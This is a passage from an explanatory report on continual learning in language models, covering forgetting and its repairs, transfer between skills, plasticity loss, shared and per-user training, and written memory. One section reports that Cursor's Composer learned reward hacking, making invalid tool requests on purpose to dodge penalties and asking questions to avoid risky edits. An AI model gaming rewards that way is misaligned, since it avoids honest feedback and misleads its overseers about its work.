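A repair shows that a skill survived in the fine-tuned weights only if the repair could not have supplied the skill itself. Zheng and colleagues met that condition by testing their model on questions left out of its retraining. None of these newer repairs does:

- Spectral Unforgetting starts from the original weights and adds part of the change, so the skill may come from the original.
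- HyperRepair trains its networks on labeled examples from the same 15 benchmarks that it uses for testing, or from close substitutes. Some of the improvement may be new learning, which would explain how repaired models could beat the originals.
- SFT-as-context has the original model write the reply. When Tang, Hua and colleagues gave the nutrition specialists their own answers to revise instead, the models replied in the right language just 1.3% of the time.

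The repairs show that much of the loss was unnecessary. Spectral Unforgetting produces a single set of weights with most of the old skills and nearly all of the new one. All three methods require the original model, so a company whose system keeps updating its weights could use them only if it saved earlier versions.

### Losses in skills that nobody checks

Replay, importance penalties and sparse memory all protect the skills that appear in a sample of old material. Other skills can still deteriorate, and protection might make them worse by pushing changes towards the weights they use. The two-weight example shows this if we add a third, unsampled item with input (0, 1) and target 0, which the starting weights answer correctly. Ordinary training on the new item ends at (2, 1), where the third answer is off by 1. With the old item protected, training ends at (1, 2), where the third answer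 is off by 2. No weights fit all three items, so protecting the old item shifted its error to the third.

We can only infer that this happens in real language models, because none of the studies cited here compares how unprotected skills fare when other skills are protected and when none are, at equal performance on the new task. The closest evidence is indirect. After Abro and Tahir's repair, about six of the 41 scores that fine-tuning had hardly changed were at least three points below the original, although some may have been nearly that low before the repair.

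Some evidence also suggests that a method can protect skills it doesn't target. FINCH reduced the loss of truthfulness, and Spectral Unforgetting restored some safety behavior without using any safety data. In one Llama model, fine-tuning had lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 88% to 75.5%, and Spectral Unforgetting raised it to 84%. Because neither method targets particular skills, they may be less likely to shift losses to other skills than methods that rely on a sample.

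Forgetting is most likely to go unnoticed when a company draws its replay data and its tests from the same list of skills. Test scores could then stay even across the listed skills while unlisted ones declined, leaving the model's abilities more uneven than its scores indicate.

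## What practice on one job improves, and what it leaves unchanged

A model that learns on the job would improve unevenly even if it forgot nothing. A skill improves only if the model gets tasks that use that skill or a related one, receives a usable signal of how well it did on them, and learns something that carries over to that skill.

### Three filters on experience

Each of these conditions filters the model's experience, and a rough formula combines them:

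gain_j ≈ Σ n_i × s_i × t_ij

Here n_i is the number of tasks of type i that arrive, s_i is the share of them with a usable signal, and t_ij is how much one such task improves skill j. The sum runs over all types of task. If t_ij is negative, practice on tasks of type i makes the model worse at skill j. The formula ignores diminishing returns, so it only shows which types of task the model learns from.

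Suppose an insurance company's model receives 1,000 tasks a day:

| Task | Number per day | Share with a usable signal | Usable lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 900 | 80% | 720 |
| Disputed claims | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| Suspected fraud | 10 | 20% | 2 |

Routine claims are ten times as common as disputed ones but give the model 80 times as many lessons. It gets no practice in French, so its French can improve only if practice with claims happens to help.

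The model may learn little from difficult tasks even when someone checks the results, because RL has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems where the model most needs new ways of reasoning.

### The claim that models learn only what they practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI models become good at what they get to practice, rather than drawing on one general intelligence that improves every skill. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed mainly disputes the idea that AI systems could automate AI research inside a data center and soon be superhuman at everything.

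The internet contains a great deal of writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them. A model may give persuasive advice about the card game Dominion, for example, and still play it badly. Programming is the main exception, because the code is itself the work. For other jobs, learning more efficiently from each example would not help if there were no relevant examples.

Reed doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because a simulator cannot predict what customers, voters or rivals will do. Automatic scoring is also unreliable. According to Reed, the maintainers of the software in SWE-bench, a programming test, would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has also pointed to tasks that are hard to verify.

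Continual learning could let a system pick up new skills where it is deployed, but Reed argues that researchers would still need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one. Models would have to practice through deployment, so their strengths would depend on the jobs companies gave them. Reed concedes that RL might generalize better than this, but as of May 2026 had seen no compelling evidence that it did.

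### How far training carries over

The older evidence mostly supports Reed. Harmon and colleagues counted gains and losses question by question and found that further pre-training on code or mathematics rarely improved other skills. Reasoning training brought large gains in mathematics and logic when it started from a base model, which has had only pre-training.

Transfer also depends on the skills involved. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared models trained with RL on different subjects. Models trained only on code improved by an average of 9.5% on code and 15.4% on mathematics, and those trained only on mathematics also improved in both subjects. But on knowledge-heavy tasks, models trained on mathematics, code or both got 0.3% worse on average. Training on knowledge-heavy reasoning did improve mathematics and code, so transfer between two skills can go in only one direction.

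*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that RL on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, code and science, while logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly with RL on the same subject. The proposed explanation is that pre-training had already given the model deep knowledge of mathematics, code and science, which RL on another subject could bring out. RL on other subjects helped most on the easier tests.

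Practice on one job can also make a model worse at others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), RL on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made models worse at programming. RL on code improved an instruction-tuned model on most other tasks, but a base model learned the rigid format of the code data and gave answers that the scoring software could not read. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that RL on mathematics made larger models worse at logic puzzles. The effect also depends on the starting model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics data. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other declined.

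Some results from 2026 show much broader transfer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. In one experiment, RL used only examples from a command-line terminal, but the model also improved in three other environments:

| Environment | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (used in training) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 |
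| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Calls to outside tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

The gains in the other environments, which use different commands and formats, show that the model had not simply memorized terminal output. The paper concludes that the model had learned general facts about how actions change an environment and how errors spread. However, these gains appeared within the first ten training steps. The model had never been trained to make such predictions, and a few steps may have been enough to teach it to apply what it already knew.

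*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports another useful transfer between kinds of work. In *ROSS* (2026), a Qwen model relearned from its own attempts at mathematics problems and improved on every test of programming and instruction-following in the comparison. Its score for using tools over several turns rose from 44.1 to 45.6. When the model relearned from programming attempts instead, its score fell by 1.8 points on one mathematics contest and rose by 1.6 and 2.7 on two others.

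Training can change a model's conduct more broadly than its skills. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), older Claude models learned to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and their own misbehavior in one set of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved seemingly unrelated behavior. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI changed a model's answers to similar material, yet made no detectable difference when the model worked as an agent.

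The claim that models get good only at what they practice is therefore too strong. RL on one subject can improve a model's performance on others, sometimes by nearly as much as on the subject it trains. But most of these gains are in reasoning, programming and computer use, where results are fairly easy to check and pre-training supplies plenty of background. None of the studies tested the kinds of work Reed has in mind, such as raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group.

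### Why better elicitation can look like new ability

Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge or skills it already has. Base models often need carefully written prompts to do this. After instruction tuning, a plain question is enough, so scores can rise sharply even if the model has learned nothing new about the subject. Harmon and colleagues conclude that when reasoning training starts with a base model, much of the gain comes from better instruction-following.

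RL can produce a similar effect by making a rare success common. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts (its pass@1). The chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (its pass@256) is then 99.4%. If RL raises the success rate to 60%, a user who asks once will see a large improvement, even though the model could already find the answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes earlier work in which ordinary RL often raised pass@1 without raising pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowered pass@k for large k.

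Elicitation does not explain every gain. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked math problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. RL made a noticeable share of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve other problems as training continued, which offset much of this progress in the average. However, 256 failures do not prove that a model lacks an ability, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

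The two explanations can also overlap. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can create new abilities by improving the small steps that make up a long solution. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time will complete all ten in only 0.6% of its attempts. At 95% per step, it will complete all ten in 60% of them. Users would see this as a new skill, even though the model could already do every step.

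Elicitation can quickly raise a deployed model's scores on its job, but the gains stop once the model reliably uses what it already knows. Further improvement requires new knowledge or methods, and whether the model acquires them depends much more on which tasks and signals the job provides.

### The search for cumulative learning

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, AI researcher Andrew Lampinen credits larger models and broad pre-training with reducing interference. He argues that the field has spent too much effort on forgetting and that weak positive transfer is now the larger problem. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts, for example, picks up the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks but still can't be relied on to learn a new field as efficiently.

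Models often learn well from material in the prompt, but there is no general method for making that learning last. Lampinen lists several partial remedies, including keeping written notes, retrieving old documents, distilling the prompt's contents into the weights, and having a model work out the consequences of new information and then train on them. Combining these methods may be enough. If not, developers may have to remove the sharp boundary between what a model learns from a prompt and what it stores in its weights, since people have no such boundary.

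Two studies trained models to become better learners. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of related tasks, so that it could use experience from one task in the next. Some of the improvement carried over to kinds of tasks not included in the training. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) taught a model to learn from textbooks while working on mathematical proofs. On a separate test of learning from material in the prompt, its score rose by 4.5 percentage points for reasoning with specialist knowledge and by 1.2 for applying systems of rules. Models trained with fixed passages, rather than finding their own, did worse than the original model on a search test.

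These results suggest that models can learn better ways of learning, but the gains are modest and uneven. The results also do not show that forgetting no longer matters for a model that learns from one narrow job.

### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem in several kinds of network. In one experiment, an image classifier learned to tell apart two types of object, such as cats and houses, then moved on to a new pair. Each task had 1,200 training images, and the tasks did not get harder over time. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did little or no better than a simple linear model.

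In another experiment, a classifier learned 100 types of object, five at a time, while continuing to train on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same types, but after 40 types it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then its performance collapsed, even though its surroundings never changed.

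Many of the networks' units had become dormant, meaning that they were inactive on almost every input. A unit that always outputs zero gets no gradient, so it cannot learn its way back into use. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives each unit a utility score u and updates it at every training step:

u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's output and w_out are the weights on its outgoing connections. From time to time, the algorithm replaces the mature unit with the lowest score by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit can then learn without immediately changing the network's output. In the test with 100 object types, the algorithm replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates, and the network no longer lost plasticity.

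### Plasticity in language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. They trained the models on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to see how fast it learned, then discarded the copy.

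Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest started to decline after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. A power law describes when the decline began:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks the model reads before the decline. Doubling a model's size multiplies the number of tokens it can read before the decline by about 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both figures are extrapolations, but they agree with an earlier study by Springer and colleagues. In that study, 1-billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, while 7-billion-weight models showed no consistent problem at 2 trillion.

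The smaller model is predicted to start losing plasticity at 1,800 tokens per weight. Some compact commercial models train on as many as 60,000, so they may already have lost some plasticity before deployment. But the effect was small in these experiments, and the models kept learning. Three of the models lost plasticity even when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, without the abrupt changes of task that, Lampinen notes, some researchers blame for the problem. The researchers found dormant units in some models but no single cause that explained the decline in all of them.

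Narrow training may slow a model's learning of other subjects much sooner. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, trained language models on about 100 million tokens of medical research from PubMed. At intervals, they tested how quickly the models could learn school mathematics, programming and general question-answering. The models became slower at learning all three, but not noticeably slower at learning more PubMed text.

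Ren and colleagues trace part of the problem to the output layer, which turns a model's internal signals into probabilities for the next token. Training signals have to pass back through that layer to reach the rest of the network. The researchers measured how much gets through:

R = average of ‖Wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

W holds the output layer's weights, and g is the difference between the correct answer and the model's predicted probabilities. As PubMed training continued, R fell for the three unrelated tasks but not for PubMed. Restoring the original output layer recovered some of the lost learning speed, and this helped most where R had fallen furthest.

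This experiment resembles a model learning from one job more closely than the multilingual test does. It suggests that such a model could stay quick to learn more of the same work while becoming slower to learn anything else. Forgetting may cause some of the slowdown, since a model that has lost general knowledge has less to build on when learning a new task.

### Whether forgetting is curable

Rich Sutton has called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". According to Sequoia Capital, he expects the cure to come from the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he helped develop. Sutton and his Oak Lab co-founder, Khurram Javed, also argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and need constant updating.

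The published results support a narrower claim. Dohare and colleagues distinguish loss of plasticity from catastrophic forgetting, and their test largely removed forgetting because the classifier kept training on its old types of object. Continual backpropagation avoids some damage by replacing only the least useful units. But ordinary training still changes all the other weights, and a unit that matters only to a rarely used skill could look useless and be replaced.

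Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that forgetting can often be reversed, in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*. They trained small language models on classification tasks one after another, then froze everything except the output layer and retrained that. For models that had used replay or distillation, this closed 96% to 99% of the performance gap with a model trained on all the tasks together. For models trained with plain fine-tuning, it closed about three quarters. The result helps explain the forgetting but doesn't provide a way to fix it, because retraining the output layer requires examples of the forgotten tasks.

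Kim and colleagues also found that the better a method preserved a model's internal representations of old tasks, the less it tended to improve the representations of new ones. The correlation between preservation and improvement averaged −0.74 and was negative in all 150 combinations of model and measurement method.

Sutton's newer design, described in *The Oak Architecture*, goes further than continual backpropagation. Every part of the system keeps learning, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the system adjusts by testing itself on incoming data. This could in principle prevent forgetting. In the two-weight example, a learning rate of zero for w₁ would protect the old item just as elastic weight consolidation does. But if incoming data sets the learning rates, nothing in that data would lead the system to protect the weights for a skill that the job never uses.

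## Shared models, separate copies and written memory

Where an AI system stores its experience determines which users are affected when its abilities change. Suppose that training on insurance claims makes a model worse at French. If everybody shares that model, its French gets worse for every user. If the training changes only the insurer's own copy, only the insurer is affected. If the system writes notes about the claims instead, its weights don't change, so the French stored in them is unaffected.

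Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort continual learning into three levels by what changes:

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| CL1, in-context | The text in the context window | Until the session ends |
| CL2, storage-based | Notes or other records outside the model | Across sessions |
| CL3, parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Across sessions |

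CL1 normally affects one user at a time. Developers can apply CL2 and CL3 to each user separately or to one shared system, and they can combine levels.

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that copies of a system develop differently once they encounter different users and tasks. One danger they list is "unbalanced specialisation", in which improving in one field makes a system worse in others. They warn that this could make a system more uneven in its abilities and harder to use reliably.

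### One model that learns from all its users

Cursor's Composer, a model that writes and edits code, comes close to CL3 with a single shared model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the company's training loop:

1. Cursor records how users respond to the current version and turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. RL adjusts all the model's weights according to those rewards.
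3. The company tests the new version for significant drops in performance, using CursorBench and other tests.
4. If the results are good, the new version goes out to users and the loop starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. This training is a borderline case of continual learning, because Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude ordinary releases of new versions and Cursor still tests each version before release. The short cycle keeps the training data on-policy or nearly so, which tends to reduce forgetting. Cursor itself wants such data because the rewards are noisy, and older data would make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

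The company uses real interactions because users are much harder to simulate than computers. Using them partly answers Reed's objection that simulators cannot predict what people will do, at least for a product that already has many users.

In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. They also don't say how many updates produced these gains, so the effect of a single update is unknown. The figures are for Composer 1.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the company has since built two newer versions on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

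Composer also learned to earn better rewards without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first threw out any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

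Another problem came from rewards that depended partly on the model's edits. Composer could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. If uncorrected, both habits could have made Composer's abilities more uneven, because they let the model avoid feedback on the tasks where it was weakest.

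Cursor reports no results for skills outside programming, so it is unclear whether Composer has lost any of them. Cursor's pre-release tests could also miss a slow decline if they compare each version only with the one before. Almost any test would miss a loss of 0.1 points per release, but at four releases a day the losses would total 12 points in a month. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal such a decline if the tests covered the affected skill.

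Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or kinds of work. Training on interactions from one group of users would naturally produce such a version, and each version would develop its own strengths and weaknesses.

### Pooling experience across jobs

Composer combines the experience of many programmers. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel imagined this happening across the whole economy. People cannot copy what they learn on the job into a colleague's head, but AI models could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". If the copies worked in every occupation, a single model would in effect learn every job at once. Patel thought such a model might quickly become a superintelligence, even without further improvements to its learning algorithm.

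Greenblatt replied that this might take longer if efficient learning needs a lot of computing power, but expected AI companies to overcome inefficient learning in several ways. For example, a model can learn something once, even if that takes a lot of computing power, and many copies can then use what it learned.

Patel's essay does not discuss interference, which could prevent a pooled model from being good at every job. The first-order part of the earlier formula for one training step shows when this happens. If one model trains on a mixture of jobs, the loss on job j changes by about

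ΔL_j ≈ −η [p_j ‖g_j‖² + Σ p_k (g_j · g_k)]

Here p_j is job j's share of the training data, g_j is its gradient, and the sum runs over all the other jobs k. The first term in the brackets is the benefit of training on job j. The second is the effect of training on the other jobs, which is harmful when their gradients conflict with g_j.

Suppose two jobs have gradients of length 1 with a dot product of −0.2. If each job supplies half the data, the expression in brackets equals 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the model improves at both. If job j supplies only 10%, the expression equals 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, and the model gets worse at job j even while training on it.

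This harm may be temporary. Once the model has nearly mastered the common job, that job's gradient shrinks and performance on the rare job can catch up, as Huang and colleagues saw in wide networks. A broad mixture of jobs also works like replay, because each job's data can repair damage that the others cause, so pooling should cause less forgetting than training on one narrow job. Pooling would not protect skills that none of the jobs use. It also could not satisfy two companies that want opposite answers to the same prompt unless the model had information about which company it was serving.

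The copies would also need to share their experience rather than just average their weights. In the two-weight example, a copy that learned the new item ended at (2, 1), while a copy that had practiced only the old item would still be at (1, 0). Their average, (1.5, 0.5), predicts 1.5 for the old item and 2 for the new one, but the targets are 1 and 3. Training one model on both items reaches (1, 2), which predicts both targets correctly.

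### Separate weights for each user or company

A developer can avoid interference between customers by giving each its own trained weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders describe doing this for teams within companies. They train adapters on a team's documents and interactions, using methods such as SFT, RL and on-policy distillation, so that the model keeps improving at what that team cares about.

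Since the main model stays frozen, one team's training cannot harm another team's version of the model. But an active adapter can still cause forgetting, and a team that keeps training the same adapter can overwrite what it learned earlier.

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tested what happens when one adapter keeps learning. They used three models small enough to run on a laptop, with about a billion weights or fewer. Each model trained a single LoRA adapter on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples per task and no replay:

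- deciding whether a central bank's statement favors higher interest rates, lower rates or neither;
- answering school science questions;
- solving arithmetic problems.

The table shows accuracy at different points in the sequence. The starting scores and those from just before the arithmetic training are derived from the changes the researchers report.

| Model | Arithmetic at the start | Just before arithmetic training | Just after it | Average of all three tasks at the start | Average at the end |
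|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 37.1% | 34.2% | 13.6% | 40.4% | 32.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 37.1% | 49.0% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.6% | 44.0% | 24.3% | 42.5% | 48.5% |

The models differed widely in how well they retained earlier tasks. By the end, Gemma's accuracy on the first two tasks was an average of 19.3 points lower than just after it learned each one. Llama's was 5.2 points lower, and Qwen's was 3.0 points higher. Gemma forgot quickly, dropping from 54.7% on the central bank task to about 31% after learning the science questions.

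Llama's average hides a more uneven result. It rose by six points over the whole sequence, even though Llama's arithmetic score fell by half.

Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic. A likely reason is that the training answers contained only the final number, which may have taught the models to answer at once instead of writing out their working, as they could before. If so, the damage came from poor training examples rather than interference between tasks.

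Paula and colleagues also ran the tasks in reverse order. Gemma's final average was 40.7%, almost nine points higher than in the original order, while the results for Qwen and Llama changed by less than three points. Two copies of a model can end up with different abilities if they learn from the same examples in a different order.

The researchers then tested whether a simple measurement could predict forgetting. They kept a fixed set of reference questions out of training and used it to track KL(new ‖ base), each model's distance from its original version. After the first task, Gemma's average accuracy had risen, but its distance was already 3.0, compared with about 0.5 for the other two models, and it later forgot the most. Across all saved versions, greater distance went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.68). The correlation was −0.85 in the original task order but only −0.29 in the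 reverse order, so a large distance is a reason to run more tests, but it doesn't reliably predict forgetting.

The study used standard test questions instead of real users' data, and larger models may forget less. A separate adapter for each task would stop the tasks from overwriting one another, but the system would have to choose the right adapter for every request.

Separate copies also require more testing. A developer can test one shared model after every update, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every update infeasible when a system adapts often and differently for each user. They propose letting test copies learn from many simulated histories before release, then using the results to predict how real copies will develop. They acknowledge that these predictions could fail if small differences in experience lead to large differences in behavior. Researchers don't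 yet know how often this happens in AI systems.

### Frozen weights with written memory

At the second level, CL2, a system learns by writing notes while its weights stay frozen. Learning therefore can't overwrite the skills in the weights, and clearing the notes restores the original system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to correcting a reference book, and removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery.

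Notes can still make a system perform worse, because they become part of the prompt. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that outside memory moves the stability-plasticity trade-off without removing it. A system that saves new records freely learns quickly but fills its memory with duplicates and contradictions. Interference then happens when the system looks up records and builds its prompt.

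*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) measured this kind of interference in a system that repairs code. The system saved useful instructions as it worked through several families of tasks, but an instruction from one family could hurt performance on another. When the system looked up only instructions from the current task's family, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816, even though the saved instructions were the same.

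In a larger test with 27 randomly ordered sequences of tasks, separating the memory by family raised the average score by 0.063 over one shared memory and by 0.055 over a system that never updated its memory. The shared memory therefore scored slightly lower than the memory that was never updated. This matters for Patel's idea because copies that pooled their notes would face the same problem, although sorting notes by task is much easier than separating skills inside a set of weights.

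In *AGENTCL* (2026), Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues studied how the choice of tasks affects the results. They built task sequences in which earlier solutions, evidence or procedures were useful later, and compared them with ordinary sequences, where such reuse wasn't guaranteed. The tasks covered programming, online research and reasoning about language.

The memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new lessons on the specially built sequences, but barely differed on ordinary ones. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. Shu and colleagues conclude that memory designs need a better balance between learning new things and reusing old lessons reliably. Their results also suggest that a test full of reusable lessons will make a system look like a better learner than it would be in a job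 with few of them.

### Comparing notes with a full history

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of memory on six realistic tasks, including work on a software project, sales forecasting and poker. Each task has a hidden pattern that a system can discover only through experience. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with quirks such as obscure labels and a mix of prices in cents and dollars. A system that learns these quirks needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

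A strong model can score well on such tasks without learning anything. To separate learning from existing ability, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question:

normalized gain = (r_experienced − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

Here r is the average reward and r_max is the highest possible one. If a system scores 40 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with experience, it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%.

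The table shows the results for two models. "Full history", a form of CL1, keeps the whole record of earlier work in the context window. In the notepad system, the model edits its own notes. Mem0 extracts individual memories automatically and looks up the most relevant ones, while ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Claude Code and Codex are programming assistants that summarize a conversation when it gets too long.

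| Memory system | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

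Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The full history did beat ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 did just as well with the same model. Several of the differences are also small compared with the margins of error. In addition, a full history eventually outgrows the context window. Each task was a sequence of at most about 90 problems, far fewer than a system would meet in a job lasting months.

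The study divided each system's gain into stability, measured on the first question after a task changed, when the system could rely only on older lessons, and plasticity, measured on the questions that followed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. The full history and Claude Code adapted quickly. ACE and the full history with GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability, so their gains came mainly from repeated practice on the same version of a task.

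Written memory did better in other tests. *SCLATE* (2026) compared memory setups across ten models and found that every setup beat having no memory. However, adding a separate memory system gave a lower score than the agent software's built-in memory in 11 of 50 comparisons. *ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 connected tasks in each of five fields. Working through the tasks in sequence generally helped, but the benefit varied widely across models and fields.

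The models tested in *Continual Learning Bench* are now several generations old, and Epoch AI's board-game results suggest that newer models learn much more from notes. Asawa and colleagues tested no system that changes its weights, so their results cannot show whether training would have worked better on the same tasks.

Written memory makes a capability profile uneven mainly by improving the skills that the notes cover. Other skills stay near their original level as long as the system leaves irrelevant notes out of the prompt. But notes can only help with lessons the model can work out and write down. One of the six tasks asked systems to draw conclusions from a series of medical studies. Experts confirmed that the hidden pattern was learnable, but none of the systems found it. Misleading correlations seem to have confused them, and saving those correlations as lessons would have made the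 next answer worse.

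## Whether continual learning evens out abilities or makes them uneven in new ways

Learning from its work could make a system's abilities more even, because experience fills gaps in its knowledge, or less even, because it practices some skills and forgets others.

### Filling gaps in local knowledge

Some of a model's weaknesses come from things it had no chance to learn in training. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes a colleague who manages research finances at Georgetown University. The work isn't intellectually difficult, but it involves several awkward computer systems, partly outdated guidance, and knowing whom to call for an exception. All of this is very hard to paste into a model's context window. A new employee picks it up over time, and a model that kept learning might do the same.

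In *The Shape of AI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who helped introduce the term "jagged frontier", also sees the lack of lasting learning as a major source of jaggedness. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, went further in a November 2025 interview with Patel. Sutskever said that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. A superintelligence might likewise start like a very bright 15-year-old and learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Such a system would be even in its ability to learn, regardless of what it knew at the time.

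A model that learns on the job corrects only the weaknesses that the job exposes. Toner suspects that a model built to handle Georgetown's systems would have to start again at another university. Mollick notes that AI companies deliberately work on whatever is holding their models back, as they did with mathematics. A deployed model, by contrast, has to learn from whatever tasks it is given.

### Whether larger models forget less

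For abilities to even out, old skills also have to survive. The case for optimism is that larger models forget less, which Lampinen puts down to weaker interference. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect in five models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text and found that a formula predicted the loss on general text afterwards:

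L_after = L_before + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens of new text, and p is the share of old pre-training text mixed in. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. For legal text, α is 0.78, β is 0.36 and B is 263. Doubling the model's size therefore cuts the middle term by about 42%, and training on ten times as much new text more than doubles it. Mixing in 1% of old text helps as much as making the model 3.6 times larger, since 1 + 263 × 0.01 = 3.63.

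That remedy needs few resources, but the loss is averaged over general text, so it would hardly change if the model lost a rare skill. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights also forgot much less than one with half a billion. However, after training on 54 million sentence pairs, some specialized translation models could barely translate between languages missing from that training.

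*A Deafening Silence* (2026) suggests that larger models may forget less because they have had less training for their size. In the Pythia family of models, forgetting fell from 3.1 nats at 160 million weights to 0.10 at 12 billion. All the models had the same training budget, so the larger ones saw far fewer tokens per weight. With longer training, the larger models forgot more too, so the researchers called forgetting at scale "deferred rather than absent". Shenfeld and colleagues had likewise found that size did not improve the trade-off when models learned chemistry through SFT. A larger model may therefore forget less from each example but still forget a good deal over a long job.

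### The case for many specialists

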